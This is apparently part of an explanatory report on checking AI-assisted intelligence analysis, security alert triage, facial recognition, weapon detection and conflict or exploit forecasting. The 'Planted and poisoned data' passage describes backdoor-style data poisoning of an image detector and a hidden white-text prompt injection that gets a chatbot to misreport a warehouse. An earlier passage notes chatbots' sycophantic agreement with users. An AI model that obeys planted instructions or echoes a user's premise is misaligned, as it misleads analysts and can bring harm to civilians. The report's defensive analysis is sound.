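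Bayes' theorem shows how much the repetition matters. Suppose the analysts in the warehouse case start with a 10% chance that there are rockets inside, or odds of 1 to 9. Three reports then arrive, each three times as likely to appear if the rockets are there as if they are not. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, giving 27 to 9, or 75%. If all three repeat the same informant, the odds are multiplied by 3 only once, giving 3 to 9, or 25%. To tell these situations apart, someone has to trace each report back to the person, sensor or document where it started. A search tool that removes identical copies is not enough, because it treats a paraphrase or a translation as a new document.

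### Questions that can only confirm

Software can mislead a user even when every item it finds is real. Andrew Moore, CENTCOM's first adviser on AI (*U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore*, 2023), has described a scenario in which this happens, according to the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet that carried a report by the Fars news agency. A soldier suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be linked to military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this. Within seconds it produces 15,000 items that seem to support him, but the house may still be the wrong one.

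The scenario is hypothetical, and Moore has a commercial interest in the subject. He runs Lovelace AI, whose software, according to Queirós in *A Calculated Decision*, turns satellite images, sensor readings and text reports into information for military commanders and other users. The reasoning still holds up, because black pickups are common, and a search of a database with millions of records for anything that might connect a house, a pickup and military activity will return a long list almost anywhere.

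The number of items means little until the analyst knows how many would turn up if the suspicion were wrong. To estimate this, the analyst can run the same search on houses that nobody suspects. If a similar house across town, also with a pickup outside, yields 14,000 items, the original 15,000 are hardly evidence. The analyst can also ask for evidence that the suspected house is an ordinary home, such as children's school records or a plumber's business registration. The results may include items that the first search left out because they did not fit the suspicion.

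Some chatbots also tend to agree with the view in the user's question, which researchers call sycophancy. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told GZERO Media that the American military knows about this problem but lacks "sufficient fixes". Wording therefore matters, because asking "What is in this warehouse, and how do we know?" leaves the answer more open than telling the chatbot to "Show that this warehouse holds rockets".

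### Planted and poisoned data

An adversary who knows that an army relies on such tools can try to plant false items, such as forged documents or staged photographs, in the material the tools analyse. The adversary can also try to poison the data from which a model learns by adding false examples or altering existing ones. In an invented case of poisoning, an adversary adds pictures of rocket trucks with a white stripe on the roof to a public image collection and labels them as buses. A detector trained on that collection might work normally in most tests but report a bus whenever a striped truck appears. Planted documents can also carry hidden instructions, such as a sentence in tiny white type instructing a chatbot to describe a warehouse as empty. The sentence may affect the chatbot's summary because a language model cannot reliably separate the text it should summarise from the instructions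 it should follow.

Decision support systems are increasingly exposed to false information, according to Homeland Security Newswire. They generally work better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to combine their secret sources with commercial and public information. This makes the systems more useful but also gives outsiders more ways to feed them false information, and AI makes it easy to produce forged documents and synthetic images in large numbers. The effects may go further than the adversary intends. For example, a false trail meant only to draw fire towards an empty building could lead to an attack on the people who live beside it.

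Merging the sources also makes planted items harder to spot. Suppose the armed group's opponents publish 200 social media posts about rockets in the warehouse. An analyst who saw the posts alone might notice that they all came from new accounts. In a combined answer, they appear beside the intercepted call and may make "pipes" seem to mean rockets. The call then seems to confirm the posts, even though the posts influenced how it was interpreted. The army can reduce this risk by having someone interpret the call before seeing any public material, and by asking how much effort each item would take to fake. Heavy trucks arriving at night for a month are harder to stage than 200 posts, which take an afternoon, though armies have built convincing decoys.

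### Checks against the analytic standards

Officials told CNN that there is no single set of American rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations, according to Ynetnews. General standards for intelligence analysis do exist. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, requires American intelligence products to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, to explain uncertainty, to separate information from assumptions and judgements, and to consider alternatives. The directive predates today's chatbots and gives no method for checking one. But a sentence in a report has to meet the same requirements whoever or whatever drafted it. An analyst in the warehouse case could apply them as follows:

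- Open the recording, picture or document behind every statement on which the conclusion depends, and note its date. Record which parts software translated, matched or summarised.
- Count origins instead of documents. If two reports go back to the same informant, treat them as one.
- Keep what the source contains apart from what the analyst makes of it. That a man spoke of "pipes" is information, while the belief that he meant rockets is a judgement.
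- Write down at least one innocent explanation, such as a plumbing business, and search for evidence of it just as hard.
- Give the originals to a colleague who has not seen the summary, and compare conclusions.

No team has time to do all this for every sentence, so the effort should go first to claims that would change the decision if they were false. For the Chinese ship, that was the claim that the cargo was nuclear, because without it there would have been no reason to board. An error in the ship's length or last port would have mattered little.

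A second chatbot is a weak substitute for a colleague. If it is given the same selected passages, it will miss whatever they leave out, and models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. It can still be useful for narrow tasks, such as listing every statement in a draft that has no matching passage, because a person can quickly check each result.

### Reporting uncertainty to decision-makers

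Analysts also have to tell a commander how likely the conclusion is. In the warehouse case, suppose they judge that there is an 80% chance that the call concerned this warehouse. If it did, they put the chance that the delivery took place at 85%, and if it took place, the chance that "pipes" meant rockets at 70%. The chance that the delivery brought rockets to the warehouse is then

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.476,

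or about 48%. Each step looked more likely than not, but the conclusion is close to a coin toss. A summary that turned each "probably" into a plain statement would read "Rockets arrived at the warehouse on Thursday".

Directive 203 gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for such results:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
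| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Fixed terms help because readers attach very different numbers to words such as "possible". They also make it easier to notice the common mistake of treating an AI program's score as the probability of a broader conclusion. If a detector gives "truck" a score of 0.91, that score applies to one label in one picture. It does not make any conclusion about the warehouse "very likely", and it is reliable evidence of a truck only if someone has checked the detector's calibration on similar pictures.

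The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgement, which depends on the strength of the evidence and reasoning. It forbids analysts to combine the two in one sentence, because a phrase such as "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. The warehouse report might therefore state: "There is a roughly even chance that Thursday's delivery brought rockets to the warehouse. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it depends on one intercepted call and on a machine translation of an ambiguous word."

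It is harder to decide how much technical detail to add. A commander with ten minutes cannot use a page of error rates, but a report that leaves out the machine's role gives no warning of where the machine might fail. The Alan Turing Institute's 2024 report *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* recommends presenting the information in layers, with a main assessment that is clear to readers without technical training and details of the system's performance and limits for those who want them. For the warehouse, the top layer would have to mention the machine translation, because the conclusion depends on that one word. The detector's error rate could go in an annex. The report to the commander should also state what could change the assessment. For example, a linguist could listen to the recording, which might take half an hour and could move the estimate well away from 48%.

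## Sorting cyber alerts and reading camera images

People who watch computer networks and security cameras use software that raises alerts all day, and they must judge whether each one is real. They rarely have half an hour for a single alert, whereas an analyst who doubts a word in an intercepted call can ask a linguist to listen to the recording again.

### How a security operations centre handles an alert

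A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts call the sorting of alerts triage. For example, analysts might receive an alert because an accountant's laptop ran a command at 3 a.m. and downloaded a program from an unfamiliar address.

Software first collects records such as the laptop's log, the firewall's list of connections and the account's recent logins. It groups alerts that seem to belong together, so the analyst sees one case instead of six. It then adds context, including the accountant's usual hours and whether the laptop is on the company's equipment list. A ranking program scores the case against the others in the queue, and a short explanation describes what the command does. Finally, an analyst or a program closes the case as harmless or escalates it to someone who can investigate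 further and, if necessary, cut the laptop off from the network.

Mistakes in the early steps are hard to see later. If the software groups the download with a routine update that ran at the same time, an analyst who recognises the update may close both. A staff list that is a month out of date can make activity on a former employee's account look like a colleague working late.

The steps also belong to different roles. The explanation is analysis and the ranking is prediction. Closing the case is an operation, even though it may feel like doing nothing, because it ends the search for an attack and nobody is likely to reopen the case.

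### Anomaly detectors and language models

An anomaly detector models normal activity from past records and scores how far new activity departs from it. It needs no description of an attack, so it can flag a method that nobody has seen before. But unusual activity is often innocent, and flagging it produces false alarms. For example, when a company launches a service or reorganises its departments, many people start to use unfamiliar systems at once. The detector can also miss real attacks, because an intruder using an accountant's account may get a low score by logging in during office hours and opening the files the accountant usually opens.

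A language-model assistant instead reads the text of an alert and the related records and writes an account of what probably happened. It can explain an obscure command in one sentence, whereas a score of 0.97 contains no explanation. Its account can be just as fluent when it is wrong. An attacker can also mislead the assistant through text such as a file name or an email, as with planted documents.

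Detectors can raise alerts, and a language model can then filter which ones an analyst sees. The model's most important choices are which alerts to close.

### What a filter saves and what it loses

A hypothetical centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are real. An analyst needs ten minutes for each alert. The centre installs a filter that keeps 95% of the real alerts and removes 90% of the false ones.

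| | Real | False | Total | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1,667 hours |
| Passed to analysts | 95 | 990 | 1,085 | 181 hours |
| Closed by the filter | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 | None |

The filter cuts the workload by almost 90% and raises precision from 1% to about 9%, but it also closes five real alerts a day without anyone seeing them.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many alerts the centre could review without the filter. Reviewing all of them would take more than 200 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If the centre has 40 analysts, they have 320 hours, enough to review 1,920 alerts. A random selection of that size would include only about 19 of the real ones. With the filter, the same staff can review all 1,085 remaining alerts, including 95 real ones, with 139 hours to spare.

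They should spend some of those hours on the alerts that the filter closed. Only about one in 1,800 of these is real, so analysts who check 200 at random each day, which takes 33 hours, have about an 11% chance of finding a real one that day. Over 30 days they would check 6,000 and could expect to find three or four. If they found three, they would estimate that the filter loses about 4.5 real alerts a day (3 ÷ 6,000 × 8,915), but with so few finds, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to 13. Even if they found none, the filter could still be losing four a day.

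It helps to mix the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue without a label, because an analyst who knows the filter closed an alert will expect it to be harmless. The centre can also stage attacks on its own network and count how many of the resulting alerts the filter closes. This gives results faster, but only for the kinds of attack the testers think of.

### Tests of language models on alerts

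Real filters can wrongly close far more alerts than the invented one. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test in which a language model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and details of the person and computer involved. The two-day test runs included harmless but unusual events, such as a holiday and a reorganisation. The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about three. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where it had been shown part of an attack.

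An attack often sets off several alerts, so wrongly closing one does not necessarily hide the attack. In this test, however, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detectors caught had no alerts left in the analysts' queue. At the same rates, the hypothetical centre would lose 36 to 53 real alerts a day instead of five. Its review time would be nearly the same, so a manager who looked only at the hours saved would not notice the extra losses.

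*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a much better result for a system called AIDA, which used an average of 4.3 tool calls per alert. On 1,247 alerts, it left 18.4% for investigation, and 99.3% of those it dismissed were harmless. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, or roughly $1,100 for a day's alerts at the invented centre. Another approach did far worse at about the same cost.

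The 99.3% needs careful interpretation, because 99% of alerts at the invented centre are harmless before any filtering. AIDA dismissed about 1,018 alerts, of which about seven were attacks. One subset of the test alerts contained 54 attack alerts, so the full set had at least that many, and AIDA missed no more than about 13% of them. That is a useful result, but if the true share is close to 13%, AIDA missed a larger share of attacks than the invented filter, which missed 5%.

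Test sets can also contain too many attacks to resemble daily work. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 100 alerts, half of them real. GPT-5 classified 98% correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly classified all 50 real alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones, a precision of 93%. At the invented centre's base rate of one real alert in 100, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%. Claude missed one of the five real alerts in a second set, but five are too few to estimate its recall reliably.

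A buyer should also ask for recall by severity. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) measures recall separately for high-risk and critical alerts, since one missed critical threat can lead to a breach. If severe alerts are a small part of the total, a system could have 95% recall overall and still miss most of them.

### What happens when people use the assistants

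Tests on stored alerts leave out the analyst, who may correct a model's mistakes or accept them. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 people who worked with a language model, 34 on phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and 24 on intrusions. The model's help reduced false alarms in the phishing task and misses in the intrusion task. Participants also showed signs of learning when they later worked alone. The groups were small and mainly non-experts benefited, so the result may not hold for a senior analyst.

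Which outputs people see also matters. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an experiment with a Microsoft agent in which 167 outside security analysts each sorted 25 emails. The experimenters told one group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct, and asked them to review every email. In normal use, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, so no analyst would see the one in 20 of these that would be malicious at the stated rate. That share would be lower where malicious emails are rarer, but a trial in which people review every email cannot measure how many attacks get through when they don't.

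Less is known about live work. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) notes that earlier studies consistently found practitioners treating AI as an aid rather than an autonomous system, but it finds little evidence on how working conditions affect the use of language-model assistants. It cites a three-and-a-half-year anthropological study of several security operations centres, which found tensions among tools, procedures and organisations' expectations. Such tensions could easily affect triage. For example, analysts judged by the number of cases they close may be tempted to accept an assistant's confident verdict of "harmless".

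### How software matches faces

The same problem arises with camera systems, which search large crowds for rare targets. Face recognition software finds a face in a picture, turns it into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for stored images. Each comparison produces a match score, which measures how similar the two lists are. In live face recognition, the software compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the best score exceeds the threshold, the system raises an alert, and an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

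A match score is not a probability. London's Metropolitan Police use a threshold of 0.64, but a score of 0.64 does not mean there is a 64% chance that two pictures show the same person. Essex Police use a threshold of 55 with another company's software, and the two numbers can't be compared.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how the threshold and the watchlist affect the Essex software's errors. The British laboratory used video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff almost 4,000 times in total. It compared the faces in the video with about 180,000 images and calculated the false alert rates for shorter watchlists.

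| Threshold | Watchlist members recognised | False alerts with 18,000 images | False alerts with 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 passers-by | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |

A watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts, because a passer-by could be wrongly matched to any image on it. Suppose 20,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on a watchlist of 18,000. At a threshold of 55, the police could expect about nine true alerts and three or four false ones. At 45, they could expect about the same number of true alerts but 24 false ones.

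Essex Police faced this choice and kept its threshold at 55. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a scientific adviser said that lowering the threshold to 51 would let the system recognise another 1.7% of wanted people and raise the false alarm rate by 0.23 percentage points. The laboratory's false alarm rate at 55, with its full set of images, was 0.17%, so the change would more than double false alarms.

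### From the test to the street

Light and camera angle can affect recognition more than changing the threshold by a few points. A shadow or a lowered head leaves less of the face for the software to compare. The laboratory's volunteers walked on bright days, and the organisers asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, recognition at a threshold of 55 ranged from 84% on one day to 93% on another.

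A field test in Essex gave a much lower figure. According to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* reports. Both studies found that surroundings affect performance, though it is unclear how much of the gap this explains. A force planning a deployment should treat 89% as what the software can achieve under good conditions and measure recall again where the system will be used.

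Live facial recognition can be very precise on the street. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists about 2,900 alerts between January and mid-October 2026, of which the force confirmed only 17 as false. Precision can be this high even though wanted people are rare, because false alerts are much rarer. In 2024–25, the system raised ten false alerts among more than three million faces. But these records cannot show how many wanted people walked past undetected.

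A low false alert rate doesn't help if nobody on the watchlist passes the cameras. In a six-month trial at London railway stations, British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got a single alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, a crowd of that size should produce one or two false alerts, so the surprising result is the lack of true ones. Either almost nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the system missed them, and the police would need to send volunteers past the cameras to find out which.

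### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 images, the Essex software's overall rate of one false alert in 1,900 meets the British police guideline of fewer than one in 1,000. For Black women, the National Physical Laboratory expected about one in 375. The laboratory found no significant difference in false alerts at a threshold of 55, but it had only seven to analyse, from three people, which is too few to detect anything but an enormous difference.

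The same difficulty affects London's figures. Eight of ten false alerts involved Black people, but the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant in its report, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The significance of the imbalance depends on the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black and the software erred equally often for everyone, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If 30% were Black, this would happen about 0.2% of the time.

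After a crime, British police also compare images of unknown suspects, often from security cameras, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. A false match here harms someone in the database rather than the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software by searching for people who were not among the stored images. At a threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

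Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, and therefore the difference in them between racial groups. At that threshold, the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people, so missed matches still differed by group.

Raising the threshold for a match also gave the police fewer leads. Police chiefs raised it after learning of the bias in 2024, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that gave a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. To find out, forces would have to record what became of each match. The police inspectorate has suggested that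 they do not collect the data needed to judge how effective the searches are, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) presents human checks as the safeguard, with a trained operator and then an investigating officer required to examine each match. EU law has a similar two-person rule for some biometric systems. The checks should catch many errors, but the software selects the most similar faces from millions of photographs, so a false match will often look convincing to a person too. The government plans to make replacement software available in 2027. Independent testing found it highly accurate and free of bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

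### How a snack packet brought armed police to a school

Weapon detection software searches camera images for objects that look like guns. It has no watchlist, and the object may be small, blurred and half hidden by a hand. Real guns very rarely appear in front of most cameras. Suppose a school district has 7,000 cameras that each cause one false alert a year, and two real guns appear that year. The district would get about 19 false alerts a day, and only about one alert in 3,500 would be real, so someone has to review the images before armed officers respond.

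Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland has such a review. Its software, from the company Omnilert, monitors more than 7,000 cameras. Safety staff examine each alert and either confirm it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who had been eating crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

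| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three reviewers examine the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local police station |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The student, Taki Allen, told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the packet. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*.

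The software made the first mistake, but the reviewers, one of whom worked with the county police, corrected it within two minutes. The alert still reached patrol officers through the principal. The district sends alerts and cancellations to principals and other staff for information, and she did not realise that the reviewers had cancelled this one. After her report had passed through two phone conversations, the cancelled camera alert had become a report of a person with a weapon. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* says that officers rushed to the school after receiving the system's alert, an account that omits both the cancellation and the calls.

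The district responded with reminders in its annual safety training and told administrators to contact its safety director if they have concerns. The police said they would remind school officers of the procedure for calls after hours. These measures depend on people remembering them in what may look like an emergency. The district could instead withhold the notice to principals until the reviewers have decided. In this case that would have delayed the notice by about two minutes, which could matter if the gun were real, although the reviewers would still see the alert at once. Another option is to show "under review" or "cancelled" prominently on every copy of an alert. Police call-takers could also ask whether anyone has reviewed the image and what they concluded.

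## Forecasting attacks, conflicts and exploited software flaws

Reviewers can check a camera alert within minutes because the image already exists, but they can't check a forecast until the period it covers has passed. By then, people may have changed the outcome by acting on the forecast. Forecasters therefore need to decide beforehand what would count as a correct forecast.

### Steps of a usable forecast

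Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 known flaws in its software. Attackers will exploit 50 of them in the next 30 days, and the engineers have time to fix 100. A forecast that helps them choose takes six steps:

1. **Define the event, the period and the place.** "Exploited" might mean that someone attempts an attack anywhere in the world or that someone breaks into this company.
2. **Use only data available at the time.** A news report about an attack cannot help to predict that attack.
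3. **Test on later data.** A model trained on cases up to October should face cases from December.
4. **Check calibration.** Attackers should exploit about one in ten of the flaws that the model scores at 10%.
5. **Compare with a simple baseline.** If 35 of the 50 flaws are in the model's top 100, the engineers catch 70% of them. Choosing 100 at random would catch five on average.
6. **Tie a threshold to a decision.** Here the engineers' time sets the cut-off at the hundredth flaw. Elsewhere the costs of acting and of waiting set it, as with the held container at the port.

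Random choice is an easy baseline to beat. If the engineers could catch 28 of the 50 by fixing flaws with published attack code, the model would catch only seven more.

The first step also determines how hard the task is. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts 77 countries, or 40% of the total, with at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. A forecast that a country will have some conflict deaths this year is therefore often right but rarely useful. A forecast for one district in one week could guide a patrol, but conflict deaths are much rarer at that scale and so harder to predict.

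### Which software flaws attackers will exploit

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of computer security teams, offers the scores for free. Many organisations also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but does not estimate when anyone will exploit it.

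EPSS defines exploitation broadly. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) counted any attempt that their partners' sensors recorded, even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw. A score of 0.20 therefore means a 20% chance that the sensors will record an attempt to exploit the flaw somewhere, not a 20% chance that a particular company will be attacked. The first version covered a whole year, but the developers shortened the period to 30 days because users plan their repairs month by month.

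The third version used 1,477 variables, including a flaw's age, its vendor, words in its description, social media mentions and whether hacking tools could detect it. The program built a series of decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Variables about published attack code were the most influential group, and the most influential single variable was the number of references in the flaw's public record.

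Jacobs and colleagues trained this version on data up to the end of October 2022, scored all flaws as of 1 December and watched what attackers did over the next 30 days.

| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| CVSS of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| Included in Metasploit, a hacking tool | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
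| On the US government's list of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82% of the exploited flaws but required about 110,000 repairs. Choosing flaws by their EPSS scores would have covered the same share with fewer than 14,000 repairs.

Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.0162, which they call "objectively very low". The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0. But attackers tried to exploit only about 4% of flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. The model cut that error by more than half, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than a score near zero suggests. A plot of predicted against observed frequencies is better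 evidence of calibration, and the two matched closely.

The fifth and current version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, while the fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025, and a perfect one would score 1. The company trains the model and sells support for it, and it based these figures on scores from a single day, 4 May 2026.

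Independent researchers have tested the fourth version of EPSS. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the EPSS and CVSS scores as they stood 30 days after each flaw's publication. The date matters because scores can change quickly. One flaw's EPSS score was 0.035 after seven days and 0.638 after 30, so using the later score to test a decision made at seven days would have made EPSS look far better than it was.

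Each system selected 5% of the flaws, and its result was the number of these that the US government added to its list of exploited flaws over the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later listed | Chosen by EPSS | Chosen by CVSS | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March–31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January–March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A random 5% would have caught two of the 40 on average. The CVSS result also depended on an arbitrary rule, because so many flaws had the same score. In the first period, 1,678 of its 1,919 places went to flaws that scored 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places in order of publication. Other choices among the tied flaws would have caught between three and nine, still well short of 16. In the second period, other choices could have caught between one and five, so the tie-breaking rule could have reversed the order of the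 two systems.

EPSS's recall of 40% in 2025 was well below the developers' figures, but the task was different. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that the government had already listed by the day of the decision, while the developers' test included flaws that attackers had been using for years. In December 2022 the sensors detected attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws, about two thirds of all those with any recorded attempt since mid-2016. Much of the developers' recall therefore probably comes from recognising continuing attacks. This helps a company that has not yet fixed an old flaw, but it gives less assurance that EPSS can predict the first attack on a flaw.

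Security teams also need local information before they can use a score to guide repairs. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS does not account for an organisation's own protections or for the damage an attack would do. A flaw with a 20% score is more urgent on a payroll server than on a canteen menu display. The sensors Jacobs and colleagues used were also poorly placed to detect attacks on industrial equipment, medical devices and cars, so a low score is weak evidence of safety for those systems.

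### Continuing wars and new outbreaks

The difference between continuing and new events also matters in conflict forecasting. VIEWS, an early-warning system run by researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, makes monthly predictions of deaths in conflicts that involve a state. PRIO's *VIEWS* gives the forecast range as one to 36 months ahead.

Most of the system's predictive power comes from past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports an earlier version's results for 2015–17, measured as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen violent case above a randomly chosen peaceful one. A basic model scored 0.63, where guessing would score 0.50. Adding conflict history raised this to 0.89, and combining all the models raised it only to 0.95. The combined system's average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that were correct across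 all thresholds, was just 0.28, so false alarms remained common.

A persistence model, a simple baseline, repeats the last observed figure for each place. It does well during a long war but cannot predict a new one. Forecasters can therefore publish good overall results while missing the outbreaks that diplomats most want to know about. Hegre et al. (2020) found that VIEWS's published forecasts for July 2018 to December 2019 performed well compared with the system's earlier tests. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) still lists escalation and the start and end of conflicts as difficulties for VIEWS.

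Common error measures make this worse because they favor models that predict peace. In a hypothetical region of 1,000 quiet districts, fighting will break out in five and kill 50 people in each. A model that forecasts no deaths anywhere has a total error of 250 deaths. A second model forecasts 50 deaths in each of 20 districts, including three of the five. It misses 100 deaths and predicts 850 that do not occur, for a total error of 950. The second model's error is almost four times as large, but only that model gives an aid agency any warning. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) proposes assessing models both on their error where fighting is already under way and on their success at predicting outbreaks elsewhere.

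Models that find the right area often get the date wrong. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes models that predict where deaths will occur better than when. In one area of Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the model's simulated outcomes contained no deaths, but serious violence followed. One case is not enough to judge the model's calibration.

Researchers have tried other kinds of data for places with no recent violence to learn from. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Mueller and Rauh used one model to reduce more than four million newspaper articles to a set of topics and a second to estimate the risk of conflict from those topics. VIEWS's organisers have also made their tests stricter. For one competition, teams submitted forecasts by the end of June 2024 for deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, and the organisers stored them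 until the outcomes were known (*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, 2024). The teams had to give a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, because the best single guess for most places is zero.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A single number can easily make forecasts of individual attacks look better than they are. Suppose an army's warning tool marks 20 districts as "very high risk" for the coming week. Attacks follow in 14 of them, and the army calls the tool 70% accurate.

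That figure is the tool's precision at its highest warning level. If insurgents attacked 100 districts that week, the tool's recall was only 14%. If they attack each of the 20 marked districts in 65% of weeks anyway, an officer who named those districts every week would expect to be right about 13 of the 20 each week. If the tool stated an 85% chance for each district, it may be overconfident, though one week of results is too little to tell. A commander would also want to know how many hours' notice the warning gave and whether it identified the post at risk or only a district that takes a day to cross.

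### Language models as forecasters

Language models have become much better at forecasting general events. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores, where lower is better, from 2024 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 by itself and 0.122 when it could see the human crowd's forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) claims that its newer system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on versions of the same benchmark.

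The questions come from prediction markets and data sets on many subjects, so this result does not show that the system can predict an ambush. Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because a forecaster who always answers "0%" scores 0.01 on events that happen 1% of the time.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) sets a task closer to military needs. A model receives 60 days of evidence about a conflict and predicts whether deaths in the next 14 days will exceed 130% of the two-week baseline. The main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and violence escalated in 21% of them. A model that always answered "no escalation" would therefore be 79% accurate. All five countries were already at war, so the test does not cover new outbreaks.

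Another weakness of tests on past events is that a model may have read about the outcome during training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to "pretend not to know" does not solve this. Evaluators can ask about events that happened after the training data ended and block later articles from any search tool the model uses. Asking about events that have not yet happened is safer still, though evaluators have to wait for the answers.

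### Changed conditions, adaptation and rare events

A model learns from past data, so its forecasts get worse when conditions change. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 4,235 newly published software flaws in October 2025 and 17,004 in October 2026. A large jump coincided with Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the company said could find flaws autonomously. A team that examines the top 5% of new flaws would have gone from examining about 210 a month to about 850. If it can still handle only 210, it will find the dangerous flaws only if they rank in the top 1.2%.

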